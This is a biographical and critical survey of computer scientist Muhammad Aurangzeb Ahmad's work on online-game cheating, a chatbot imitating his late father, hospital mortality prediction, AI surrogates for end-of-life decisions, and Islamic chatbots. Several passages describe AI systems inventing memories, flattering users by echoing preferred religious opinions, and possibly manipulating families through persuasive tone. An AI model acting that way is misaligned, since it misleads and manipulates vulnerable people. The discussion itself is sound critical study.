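# Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad: research career and writing on AI ethics

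## Education, online-game research and the simulation of his father

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He works on machine learning in hospitals and writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence, often from within the Islamic tradition. Before that he studied how people behave in online games. Since 2016 he has maintained a chatbot that imitates his late father, so that his children, who never met their grandfather, can ask it questions.

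Ahmad grew up in Pakistan, where his father imported technical books. He received his doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2011, under the computer scientist Jaideep Srivastava, according to the university's *CS&E Alum Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad Featured in Discover Magazine and PBS Documentary* (2025). His thesis used machine learning to model human behaviour in massive online games, he recalled in *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad*, an interview from about 2019 with AI and Faith, an organisation concerned with religion and AI. He then went into industry, where his employers included Ninja Metrics, a game analytics firm. Its chief executive in 2013 was Dmitri Williams, a communications scholar and a co-author of Ahmad's game papers (Knowles, 2013). In late 2015 Ahmad moved to Seattle to join Groupon, the online-deals company, where he worked on pricing and on software for moderating reviews.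 He then joined KenSci, a healthcare AI company. The two jobs may have overlapped, since a 2017 profile in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, has him still at Groupon but already lists KenSci among his workplaces.

His university titles need dates, because the sources give different ones. In 2017 GeekWire described him as an affiliate associate professor at the university's Tacoma campus. In University of Washington Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life*, an undated article written about a decade after he began the chatbot, he is an affiliate assistant professor at Bothell, a different campus, and a research fellow in the surgery department of Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. The eScience Institute's *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad*, another undated university page, has him as a postdoctoral scholar at Harborview. By 2026 Aspen Digital, which had him as a conference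 speaker, gave his posts as research scientist at Harborview and affiliate faculty at Bothell. (Affiliate posts are usually secondary appointments, so the change from associate to assistant between campuses probably means little.)

### Trust and gold farming in EverQuest II

Behavioural modelling uses recorded actions to describe or predict what people do. Online games suit it unusually well because their servers log everything each player does for months. Srivastava's group and its collaborators used such logs to study gold farmers, players who accumulate a game's currency and goods to sell for real money. Analysts at the time estimated this trade at $100 million to $1 billion a year. Game operators ban gold farmers because the sales let buyers skip the work of advancing and disrupt the game's economy. Around 2010, however, operators found gold farmers mostly by noticing odd activity or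 following up complaints.

Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues (2009), in *Mining for Gold Farmers*, treated detection as a classification problem, looking for the traits and habits that distinguish a farmer's account. The same five researchers later sought a patent on automatic detection, *Automatic Detection of Deviant Players in Massively Multiplayer Online Role Playing Games* (Williams, Ahmad and colleagues, 2013), and assigned the rights to three universities.

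*Trust Amongst Rogues?*, a 2011 conference paper by Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues, studied the traces that gold farmers also leave in their relationships with the people they work with. It used data from EverQuest II, a fantasy game in which a character can buy a house and decide who else may use it. A "visitor" may enter, a "friend" may also move objects, and a "trustee" may add or remove them, and so could empty the house. The paper used these permissions as a proxy for trust. The data covered one server from January to September 2006 and included 12,667 accounts, 38,217 characters and 43,548 houses. The operator had banned 151 of the accounts for gold farming.

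An ordinary network diagram links things only in pairs. One account can own several characters, and anyone with access to a house can pass the same access on to others, so a line between two characters does not show whose house they share. The authors therefore used a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two things, in this case an account, a character and a house. They classed characters as gold farmers if the operator's records labelled them that way. Any other character who had given a farmer a housing permission, or received one from a farmer, was classed as an "affiliate", whom the authors suspected of being an uncaught farmer. The remaining characters were classed as non-affiliates.

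Farmers had an average of 1.82 housing connections, compared with 2.73 for non-affiliates and 4.03 for affiliates. Only 0.29 of a farmer's connections were to other farmers. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that farmers trust well-connected outsiders and avoid each other, and that the affiliates are either undetected farmers or a trusted channel for moving goods.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion than this. Farmers dealt mostly with non-farmers, but almost everyone on the server was a non-farmer. Banned accounts made up about 1.2% of the server, so a farmer who picked partners at random would have had roughly 0.02 connections to other farmers. The observed figure is more than ten times that, although the comparison is rough because it sets a share of accounts against connections between characters. The finding that farmers never gave permissions to non-affiliates is true by definition,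 since any character who received one became an affiliate. The affiliates' high connectivity is also partly to be expected, because in any network the people reached by following a link have, on average, more links than people picked at random.

Housing permissions shared with a banned farmer are an easy way to find other accounts worth inspecting, but their usefulness depends on how many of the farmer's affiliates turned out to be farmers too.

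Work on cheating has since moved towards identifying individuals. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) treats bots and gold farming as well-studied problems and turns to account sharing and "boosting", where a stronger player uses someone else's account to raise its rank. The method looks for a behavioural fingerprint in match logs from the game League of Legends, assuming that each player has a distinctive style and that someone else using the account should therefore stand out.

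### Building the chatbot

Some of a person's recognisable habits may also be regular enough to imitate. Ahmad uses the term "personality emulation" for building software that answers like a particular person. He told the University of Minnesota that his work on games was probably an unconscious motive for the chatbot, and that it had taught him that parts of everyday conversation "can be emulated with relative ease".

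Ahmad's father died in 2013. Ahmad started building the simulation after his first daughter was born in 2015 and finished a first version in 2016. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) dates the first prototypes of such "griefbots" to the same years, including one that Eugenia Kuyda made in 2016 from a dead friend's text messages. Kuyda was mourning, whereas Ahmad's stated purpose was to introduce his father to people who had no memory of him.

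Ahmad built the simulation from letters, text messages, chat transcripts, video and audio. He told University of Washington Bothell that the most useful material was recorded, interview-like conversations with his father, along with recordings of bedtime stories for Ahmad's nieces and nephews. He fed the material to learning algorithms, tested the result, and added data or changed the algorithms where it went wrong. He does not expect ever to finish. Around 2017 the program could converse only on "a limited set of topics", he told The Daily Beast in *The Griefbot That Could Change How We Mourn*.

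In the Love and Radio podcast episode *Insufficient Data* (2022), Ahmad types messages to the program at a terminal. Its messages include a greeting with an endearment, a question about what he ate and a description of the weather as neither cold nor hot. When he mentions that he went to Friday prayers, the reply is that he should forgive everyone who has wronged him. Ahmad recognises the sentence because his father told him this on the phone every Friday, and it occurs several times in the data. So at least some of the program's most convincing replies are recorded phrases triggered by a fitting cue. The program can also respond to news. When Ahmad writes that he now has two daughters, born after his father's death, it produces a blessing for their health, wealth and long life, though this too could be a stock phrase. Ahmad's own description was "Partly imaginary, but it's based on the past."

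The simulation also fails visibly. At one point it answered successive questions by thanking Allah, and Ahmad remarked that it was stuck. Much of a phone call between a father and a grown son is greetings, piety, and talk of meals and weather, which are also the easiest parts to reproduce.

Speech has been harder to simulate. In the interview with AI and Faith, Ahmad named intonation as the main obstacle, since the same words can mean different things depending on how a person says them. By 2025 he had added some interactive audio, but the simulation did not yet fully reproduce his father's accent in English and Urdu. He hopes to build a digital avatar eventually, but has said he would hesitate to let young children meet an embodied version because they might mistake it for the real person.

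In *How the dearly departed could come back to life*, an essay first published in the magazine Aeon, Ahmad (2016) proposed judging the imitation with a version of the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, and in Ahmad's version it would have to pass for one particular human. He argued that it does not matter whether the software is conscious or has a soul, because the aim is to have experiences *of* a dead person, not experiences *with* that person. To the objection that a simulation will never be as rich as the original, he replied that IBM's Deep Blue beat a human chess champion without playing with a champion's artistry.

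The chess analogy is weak because the rules of chess determine who has won, while an imitation is judged against somebody's memory, and memories of the same man differ. Ahmad acknowledges this. He told University of Washington Bothell that his three older siblings remember a strict South Asian father of the 1950s, while he remembers something closer to an American hippie, and the program reproduces the father he knew. His children cannot apply the test, since they have nothing to compare the program with, and the program is one source of their idea of their grandfather.

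### Memory, dependence and consent

Ahmad has voiced doubts about such systems from the start. In 2017 he told GeekWire that the project was "fraught with ethical and moral dilemmas" and that he did not have all the answers. The 2016 essay had already raised one dilemma, which was why anyone would put up with a petulant uncle when a more agreeable simulated one is available. In the AI and Faith interview he said that because code can be edited, people could delete the unpleasant parts of a dead relative's personality, and might come to neglect the living in favor of the edited simulation. He later added that companion bots could be very addictive.

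In response, Ahmad argues that the simulation continues earlier ways of remembering the dead, from stories to photographs and then video. He told McDonald in *Professor talks about using AI to re-create deceased loved ones* that a simulation is "just a different type of memory". As a safeguard, he built the program to reply that there is insufficient data if he tells it he loves it. He intends the reply to remind him that the real world is elsewhere.

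The problem with the defence is that a chatbot, unlike a photograph, can invent things. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a chatbot of a dead relative, friend or public figure for at least a month. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to generate replies. These users chose what to tell the system and corrected it when it sounded wrong. Over time, many of the chatbots became idealised versions of the people they portrayed. One woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she did not want him to become like that. Another showed an old photograph to the chatbot of her grandmother, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the software had made it up.

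The podcast host raised a similar worry with Ahmad, asking whether the program might corrupt his memory of his father. Ahmad answered that whenever it drifts away from what his father was like, "I just prune those branches." But Li and Lan's interviewees did much the same when they corrected their chatbots, and it did not protect them. Pruning keeps the program consistent with Ahmad's memory but does not check whether that memory is accurate.

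There is some evidence that people are poor judges of how accurate these simulations are, or at least that they judge them by something other than accuracy. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people chat with two simulations of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person and the other spoke about them in the third person. A human operator passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies. Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct, and a single wrong greeting could ruin a factually accurate exchange. Many also addressed the third-person version as if it were the person. This casts doubt on safeguards, including Ahmad's, that work by reminding users what they are talking to.

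Neither study settles the matter. Li and Lan recruited on social media, where enthusiasts are easier to find, and relied on participants' accounts of their own memories without measuring any change in them. Manning and colleagues observed single sessions in which each reply took a minute or more. The objection also applies only partly to Ahmad's program, which falls back on recorded phrases and gets stuck when it runs out of them, so it is less able than an LLM to invent a windy day. The risk would grow if he made it more fluent. His children have no first-hand memories of their grandfather for it to distort, but this also makes it harder for them to notice an invention.

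Ahmad considers the experiment a success. He says his children ask the program things they might not have asked him, and are more at ease with the idea of death than their peers. They now understand that the program is not their grandfather. This is one father's account of his own family, so it is limited evidence about other children. Spitale and Germani worry that young people may struggle to understand that someone is dead when a simulation of that person still answers them. Ahmad has described a related confusion in his youngest child, who was two during the pandemic and was astonished that an aunt she knew from video calls existed outside the phone.

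The project does less well on consent. Spitale and Germani set several conditions for an acceptable simulation, including that the person intended it before death, that both sides consent, and that the family or estate looks after it. Ahmad's program has a family steward and a narrow purpose. But he did not make the recordings with a chatbot in mind, and none of his published interviews mentions his father agreeing to one. A weaker standard, which Spitale and Germani credit to Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, would accept permission from the next of kin. Ahmad is next of kin, but so are his siblings, who remember their father differently and had not seen the prototype when The Daily Beast wrote about it.

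## Healthcare machine learning: from predicting death to AI surrogates

Ahmad's healthcare research began with predicting when patients will die and later turned to what patients would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. He started in the field at KenSci, a company that grew out of the University of Washington's Tacoma campus. Samir Manjure, a longtime Microsoft executive, founded it with Ankur Teredesai, a professor at the campus. Its software searched health records, charts and bills for patterns that might predict outcomes such as which patients would return to hospital. Ahmad was its principal research data scientist and worked on making its models fair, explainable and reliable. He told AI and Faith that he had felt something was not right in his work at Groupon. He had also watched his father die, and thought that better predictions might have prepared the family.

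### Predicting death

Hospice care aims to comfort people near the end of life rather than cure them. For a patient to qualify in the United States, a clinician must estimate that they have less than six months to live. In *Death versus Data Science* (2018), Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues argued that referrals come too late. The median hospice stay in 2016 was 23 days, while hospice clinicians thought 80 to 90 days was best. In one study, doctors overestimated hospice patients' survival fivefold. The KenSci team therefore built a model to predict death six to twelve months ahead, which would leave time for several conversations. Clinicians would see the model's score in a web application and decide for themselves whether to consult palliative care or talk to the family.

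The data came from two unnamed hospital systems in the Pacific Northwest. One supplied medical records for 4,888 people with heart failure, and the other supplied insurance claims for 48,365 patients with any illness. Of the eight kinds of model the team tried, the best was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. For a baseline, the team treated hospice enrolment as the hospital's own prediction that a patient would die within six months.

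In the larger system the model caught 41% of the deaths, compared with 37% for the baseline. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who did die, was 9%, compared with 7%. Its AUC was 0.79 against 0.71. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor.)

This is a small improvement, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls the difference in AUC statistically significant with a p-value of 0.0957, but the usual cut-off is 0.05. The model's 89% accuracy is not strong evidence either. The reported figures imply that only about 2% of patients died in the window, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been about 98% accurate. The baseline is also odd. Its precision of 7%, as the paper defines it, means that 93% of people enrolled in hospice did not die within six months, yet the paper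 also says that only about one in five hospice patients nationally leaves alive.

Still, flagged patients were roughly four times as likely to die in the window as the average patient. Whether that is useful depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag only prompts a doctor to ask about a patient's wishes, ten unnecessary conversations for each timely one may be acceptable.

Others were building similar tools. *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) described a neural network that predicted death within 3 to 12 months and alerted a palliative care team. An academic medical center was already piloting it, whereas the KenSci paper left the study of clinical use for later. 2 Minute Medicine describes a later study of 1,187 patients in which mortality predictions prompted doctors to hold serious-illness conversations. Average daily spending in the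 last six months of life was lower than in the control group. That suggests the conversations changed patients' care, but spending alone cannot show whether they got the care they wanted.

### Why clinicians need reasons

A clinician who sees a high score also needs to know what produced it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, an August 2018 review by Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues, recounts a case from pneumonia research. Models that predicted patients' risk of dying in hospital had learned that asthma lowered it. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients survived more often because hospitals treated them sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could wait would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

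Some predictions don't need this scrutiny. A nursing supervisor planning shifts wants to know how many patients will arrive and rarely cares why. The review put mortality prediction at the other extreme because the score may drive critical care decisions.

The team used a method called LIME to explain the KenSci model's predictions one at a time. LIME makes small changes to a patient's data, records how the score responds, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The team first cut about 500 variables to 20 because an explanation with hundreds of terms would be unreadable. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the linear model matched the KenSci model. They reported that explanations made medical sense when R² was at least 0.65.

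But an explanation can make medical sense and still be wrong. Clinicians would probably have caught the asthma pattern because it looks absurd, but they could easily accept an error that looks plausible. The review warned that LIME's explanations may not correspond to how the underlying model works.

The two 2018 papers also differ on how to judge a model. In the mortality paper, Ahmad and colleagues played down the KenSci model's low precision because practitioners usually judge such models by AUC and recall, the share of deaths the model correctly predicts. In the review, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that physicians making hospice referrals may prefer to optimise for precision.

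### Fairness in AI surrogates

An AI surrogate infers what treatment a patient would choose when the patient cannot decide. Anyone can check a prediction of death by waiting, but a surrogate's answer is harder to check because the patient may never recover enough to confirm it. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) asked what would make such a system fair, focusing on do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, which tell clinicians not to attempt resuscitation. According to the paper, no hospital had yet used AI surrogates in clinical practice.

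The systems are meant to support substituted judgment, the standard under which a surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made. For example, if a comatose patient's kidneys fail, her daughter should refuse dialysis if the patient would have refused it, even if the daughter would choose it for herself. Most US states turn to relatives as surrogates when a patient has not named one, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate can decide based on the patient's best interests.

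Algorithmic fairness is the study of when a system's outputs or errors treat people and groups justly. Ahmad argues that the field's standard definitions of fairness cannot be used to determine whether an AI surrogate faithfully represents a patient's values.

**Demographic parity** requires a system to recommend DNR orders at the same rate in every group. Ahmad's example is that Black patients in the United States have fewer DNR orders than white patients. A model trained on hospital records would learn this pattern, and enforcing parity would remove it. But the difference may partly reflect what patients want, in which case parity would override their wishes. He therefore calls for audits that separate bias from real differences in preference.

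Yet one of the measures he suggests for routine audits is a gap in outcomes between demographic groups of "less than 5%". Suppose, to use an example that is not in his paper, that 20% of one group and 32% of another would want a DNR order. A perfect predictor would recommend orders at exactly those rates and fail the audit. To pass, it would have to wrongly recommend orders for more than 7% of the first group, wrongly withhold them from more than 7% of the second, or spread the errors across both. A gap of 5% is a reasonable trigger for an investigation, but using it as a pass mark contradicts the rest of the paper.

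The investigation would also be difficult. Ahmad favours a causal approach that would let cultural values influence a recommendation while blocking the influence of biased record-keeping. Mistrust of hospitals is hard to classify as either. A patient may refuse a DNR order because of past discrimination. The refusal is then a product of injustice, but it is also the patient's actual wish, which substituted judgment would follow.

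**Equalized odds** compares error rates across groups instead of recommendation rates. The system must recommend a DNR order equally often in every group among patients who would want one, and also among patients who would not. A perfect predictor meets both conditions. Ahmad objects that one error is more serious than the other, because a wrong DNR recommendation can lead to a patient's death, while clinicians or relatives can still revisit a missed one. He proposes penalising wrong DNR recommendations more heavily when training the model.

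A calculation, again not Ahmad's, shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would want a DNR order, and suppose that wrongly recommending one is ten times as bad as wrongly failing to. Recommending the order has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*), and not recommending it has an expected harm of *p*, so recommending it is less harmful only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. In a sample message in Ahmad's paper, a surrogate recommends comfort care at a probability of 90%, which would be just below the 91% threshold if comfort care there included a DNR order.

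The factor of ten is arbitrary, and somebody would have to choose the real one. An unwanted resuscitation can also do serious harm, so the ratio should not be as high as possible. The threshold also means little unless the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 91 of every 100 patients scored at 91% would want the order. The weighting supplements equalized odds, because a system could satisfy equalized odds and still be terrible if it wrongly recommended DNR orders for 30% of unwilling patients in every group.

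**Individual fairness** requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Two patients with the same illness and prognosis may look identical in their records, even if one values independence above all and the other follows a religious duty. Ahmad suggests adding information such as recorded spiritual preferences, but worries about privacy and about reducing morality to data. Applying this standard is also circular, because to judge which patients are similar, the designer must already know what shapes their preferences, which is the problem the surrogate was supposed to solve.

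**Temporal fairness** requires the system to keep up with changes in a patient's values. Someone who first chose aggressive treatment may later prefer comfort. A surrogate that presents outdated values as current makes what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error, and he proposes time-stamped records that patients can review and update. The error could be common, since a literature review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

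Updating an AI surrogate helps only until the patient loses capacity, which is when the surrogate comes into use. People also misjudge how they would feel in a state they have never experienced. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who say they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury. Many who suffer one find life better than they expected. A surrogate trained on their earlier statements would reproduce the misjudgment, even if they had made those statements the week before. Human surrogates who rely on the same statements have this problem too.

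### How accurate are human surrogates?

Much of the case for AI surrogates depends on how often relatives wrongly predict what patients want. Ahmad writes that relatives' accuracy rates "rarely exceed 68%", citing a 2006 review. But 68% was that review's average, and accuracy above it is common. Shalowitz and colleagues, who had worked on the review, explained that it combined 16 studies in which surrogates tried to guess patients' stated wishes for hypothetical situations. In a subset of mostly easier scenarios, the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. In a table of dementia studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median accuracy was 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

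In *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026), Ahmad makes the stronger claim that human accuracy is "near chance". He cites *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), a review of the debate over preference predictors. If chance means 50% on a yes-or-no question, his claim is inconsistent with the 68% average.

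He could be right in a stricter sense. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. Surrogates guessed correctly 76.5% of the time overall. They reached 96% when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so always answering yes would have been more accurate. The study also measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. By this measure, the surrogates knew almost nothing about the particular person beyond what most people want. However, the study covered only stroke treatment and trial enrolment, so it does not show that surrogates are near chance in general.

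AI surrogates need the same correction, so the best-known result is hard to judge. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer personal information. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

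The models' advantage over the participants' own partners is good evidence, because both faced the same question. The comparison with the 68% average is much weaker, because the scenarios differ and the gap is under three points. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much the models learned about individuals. For instance, if 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, a model that always predicted yes would score 65%.

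Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule that predicted a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for human surrogates in the same scenarios. An AI surrogate should have to beat both human surrogates and a rule like this.

Some researchers expect personal data to improve predictions of what patients would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Brian Earp and others, 2024) proposes fine-tuning an LLM on what a patient has written and chosen. Ahmad's fairness paper likewise says that models of a single patient "would fare much better" than models of populations, but gives no evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues,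 2026) cites a study in which an LLM given interview data predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype in Singapore.

These results are encouraging, but they come from people who could speak for themselves. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. Illness may change even patients who recover, so their later answers may differ from those they would have given before. The researchers propose comparing AI and human surrogates on hypothetical cases and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity. This seems the best available test, though it would not show how either kind of surrogate performs in an intensive care unit.

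### Objections and safeguards

In their editorial responding to the 2024 proposal, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubted that emails, social media posts and purchases reveal what treatment a person wants. They also noted that the most relevant data, such as answers to surveys about medical decisions, will be scarce for most people. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* quotes a similar warning from an Italian ethics committee that digital traces do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

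Ahmad proposes better documentation. For example, a note about a DNR order should record who began the discussion, what language it was in, and whether relatives or an interpreter were present. These details would help an auditor decide how much weight to give the note, though they would not help with a patient who never discussed the subject.

He also suggests that AI surrogates could help patients and families explore their values before a crisis. That may be worthwhile for other reasons, but the evidence is mixed on whether it would make relatives better surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing preferences did not improve surrogates' accuracy, while a 1994 study in the dementia table linked earlier discussion to substantially better predictions.

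Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues also questioned whether a prediction would make decisions easier for families. They imagine children who believe that dialysis will not help their mother, while software predicts from her old Facebook posts that she would want it. Ahmad would let relatives see the evidence in plain language and contest the recommendation, with disputes going to an ethics review. The children could then object, but they would still have to argue against the software's prediction of what their mother would want.

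Their most serious worry is that clinicians would treat the prediction as binding. American courts have preferred substituted judgment to best interests when they can apply it, and a system designed to calculate what the patient would choose looks like the purest form of substituted judgment. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who helped develop the 2024 proposal, told Kusterbeck that the AI "need not be followed blindly" and that surrogates and doctors could give its predictions some weight. Ahmad also wants AI surrogates to be decision aids, with every recommendation subject to clinician review and ethics oversight.

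As a safeguard, Ahmad wants hospitals to record how staff accepted, modified or rejected each recommendation. The record would make staff accountable, but it could also discourage doctors from overriding a 90% prediction, because overriding it would leave written evidence while following it would need little explanation. Requiring equally detailed reasons for accepting a recommendation would reduce this imbalance.

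In the 2026 paper, Ahmad repeats the editorial's worry and adds an objection from Islamic law, under which a guardian's task is not to reproduce the patient's preferences.

Ahmad built a chatbot of his own father, but he is wary of surrogates that talk like the patient. He expects that within a decade families may be able to discuss treatment with software that imitates a relative's way of speaking. This might comfort them, but an empathetic or persuasive tone could also manipulate their decision, and he suggests that the stakes may be too high for such systems. Unlike mistakes by the family chatbot, their mistakes could contribute to a patient's death.

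Ahmad ends the paper by saying that he does not advocate deploying AI surrogates or treat their arrival as inevitable. He wants researchers to measure disparities in AI-assisted DNR recommendations, study whether families and clinicians trust them, and explore the trade-offs in simulations before any real use. He writes that hospitals should not use the systems if they prove unsafe, untrustworthy or incompatible with human dignity, but he does not say what error rate would be too high.

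## Essays on religion and algorithms, and the study of Islamic chatbots

Ahmad has written for general readers for about as long as he has been building the simulation of his father. Much of this writing is about what changes when software makes judgments that people used to make themselves or leave to God.

Around 2016 he published two essays on that theme on the website 3 Quarks Daily. "Algocracy" is about delegating government to algorithms. The main objection is about legitimacy, and it applies even if the algorithms decide well. A benefits office might make fewer mistakes with software and still lose its claim to obedience if the people it governs cannot follow the reasoning or take part in it. "Do the Right Thing and leave Judgment to Algorithms" opens with the recording angels, who in Islamic theology write down each person's deeds. Believers trust that the judge who reads this record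 is just and knows everything, whereas a company or ministry that scores people from their data has an incomplete record and its own interests.

Ahmad has run the Islam and Science Fiction website since 2005, according to a biography in *Science Fiction and the Civic Imagination* (2017) on Henry Jenkins's blog. The site collects science fiction from the Muslim world and tracks how English-language science fiction depicts Muslims. The same biography dates his first anthology, *A Mosque Among the Stars*, to 2008, but his co-editor recalled in Pattinase's *The Genesis of "Another Mosque Among the Stars"* (2014) that they first got in touch in 2009, so one of the dates is wrong. A second anthology, *Islamicates Volume I*, had 12 stories chosen from about 78 submissions by Muslim and non-Muslim writers, according to Gizmodo's *The Surprising Intersection of Islam and Scifi*. The historian Marshall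 Hodgson coined "Islamicate" for the products, religious or not, of cultures dominated by Islam, according to a Strange Horizons review of the book.

Some of the fiction Ahmad has collected is centuries old and depicts automatons and artificial life. Sinai and Synapses, an organisation that made him a fellow, says he is particularly interested in utopias and dystopias because they show how a society sees itself.

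Salaam Gateway (2018), a news service on the Islamic economy, interviewed him about fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning from an Islamic perspective. It introduced the interview with a self-driving car that must hit either a grandmother or a child. This is an odd example, since unfairness in machine learning usually appears as a pattern across thousands of ordinary decisions rather than in one dramatic choice. In October 2019 he became a contributing fellow of AI and Faith, whose profile of him lists "algorithmic nudging at scale" among his research interests.

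In 2025 he wrote two more essays for 3 Quarks Daily: "Benevolence Beyond Code", on Confucian ethics, in which benevolence is the central virtue, and "The Gospel According to GPT", on religious chatbots. A scholarly paper on chatbots in his own tradition, Islam, followed in January 2026. He has also written for 3 Quarks Daily about AI surrogates, in "Should AI Speak for the Dying?"

### Chatbots as religious authorities

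*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) surveys the chatbots Muslims can now consult and discusses their risks, but reports no experiment. Ahmad places chatbots in a history of technologies that changed who could speak about Islam. Ottoman authorities resisted the printing press, in part because they feared errors in copies of the Quran. Cassette sermons spread in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, websites began to publish searchable fatwas (legal opinions from qualified Muslim scholars), and people came to joke about consulting "Sheikh Google".

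Ahmad thinks chatbots are fundamentally different because they compose a personal reply that can resemble a scholar's judgment. A cassette carried the voice of a particular preacher, whose training and reputation a listener could ask about. Ahmad uses the term "algorithmic religious authority" for the legitimacy people perceive in systems that generate religious guidance. Because the definition depends on what users believe, measuring this authority would require asking them whether they act on a chatbot's answer or take it to a scholar first, and the paper has no data on this.

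He proposes sorting the chatbots along five axes. The examples below come from his descriptions of individual systems.

| Axis | Positions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | State-backed, commercial, or grassroots and open-source | UAE Fatwa Council chatbot; Ask AiDeen; Ansari Chat |
| Scope | Quran only, hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds), jurisprudence, or general guidance | QuranGPT; HadithGPT; WisQu; SheikhGPT |
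| Authority posture | Educational disclaimers, or fatwa-like responses | ChatILM; SheikhGPT |
| Technical grounding | Retrieval, fine-tuning, or an opaque outside service | Ansari Chat uses retrieval; IslamicGPT discloses nothing |
| Sectarian encoding | Sunni, Shia, Salafi, Sufi and others | WisQu is Shia; most others are Sunni |

Retrieval here means that the software looks up passages in a collection of texts and then gives them to the LLM to base its answer on.

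The axes are useful because a system's position on one is only weakly related to its position on another. For example, a chatbot restricted to the Quran can still issue confident rulings. The last axis is the weakest because its categories overlap (Salafis and most Sufis are also Sunnis) and because it leaves out the schools of law, which often matter more to someone asking what to do.

Ahmad also doesn't apply the taxonomy. His comparison table has columns for source transparency and key features, but none for the five axes. It has 18 rows but covers 17 systems, because ChatILM appears twice with different descriptions. The transparency column lists the religious texts that some chatbots cite, but for others it gives only the name of the underlying model, which doesn't show a user where an answer came from.

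### One answer where jurists give several

Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the human work of deriving rulings from the sources. Scholars do this through ijtihad, or independent reasoning, and they expect careful reasoners to disagree. Sunnis accept all four of their major schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, as valid.

Islamic schools of law disagree about whether a Muslim must say the five daily prayers in congregation. The Shafi'is consider it a communal obligation, so if enough people do it, the rest are excused. The Malikis recommend it, and the Hanbalis hold that it binds each individual. Someone who asks a chatbot and gets one fluent paragraph may learn only one of these positions, without learning that it belongs to a school or that the others exist.

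This is Ahmad's central worry, and he adds that an LLM also obscures why an answer is uncertain. It can present an invented report, a weakly attested one and a respected but contested ruling in the same confident tone, whereas a scholar would normally distinguish them. He expects personalisation to make things worse, because a system tuned to please its users may keep showing them the opinions they already like. Muslims use the term "fatwa shopping" for asking around until somebody gives the answer one wanted. With a chatbot, a user only has to rephrase the question. MuslimMatters' *Can You Fatwah Shop with AI* (2025) is a commentary on the practice that uses Ansari Chat as its case study.

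A scholar who issues a fatwa is accountable for it to the community and to God. Ahmad argues that with a chatbot this responsibility spreads across developers, institutions, the people who assembled the data, and the models, so that a user who receives a bad ruling has nobody to appeal to. He doesn't say how to divide the responsibility.

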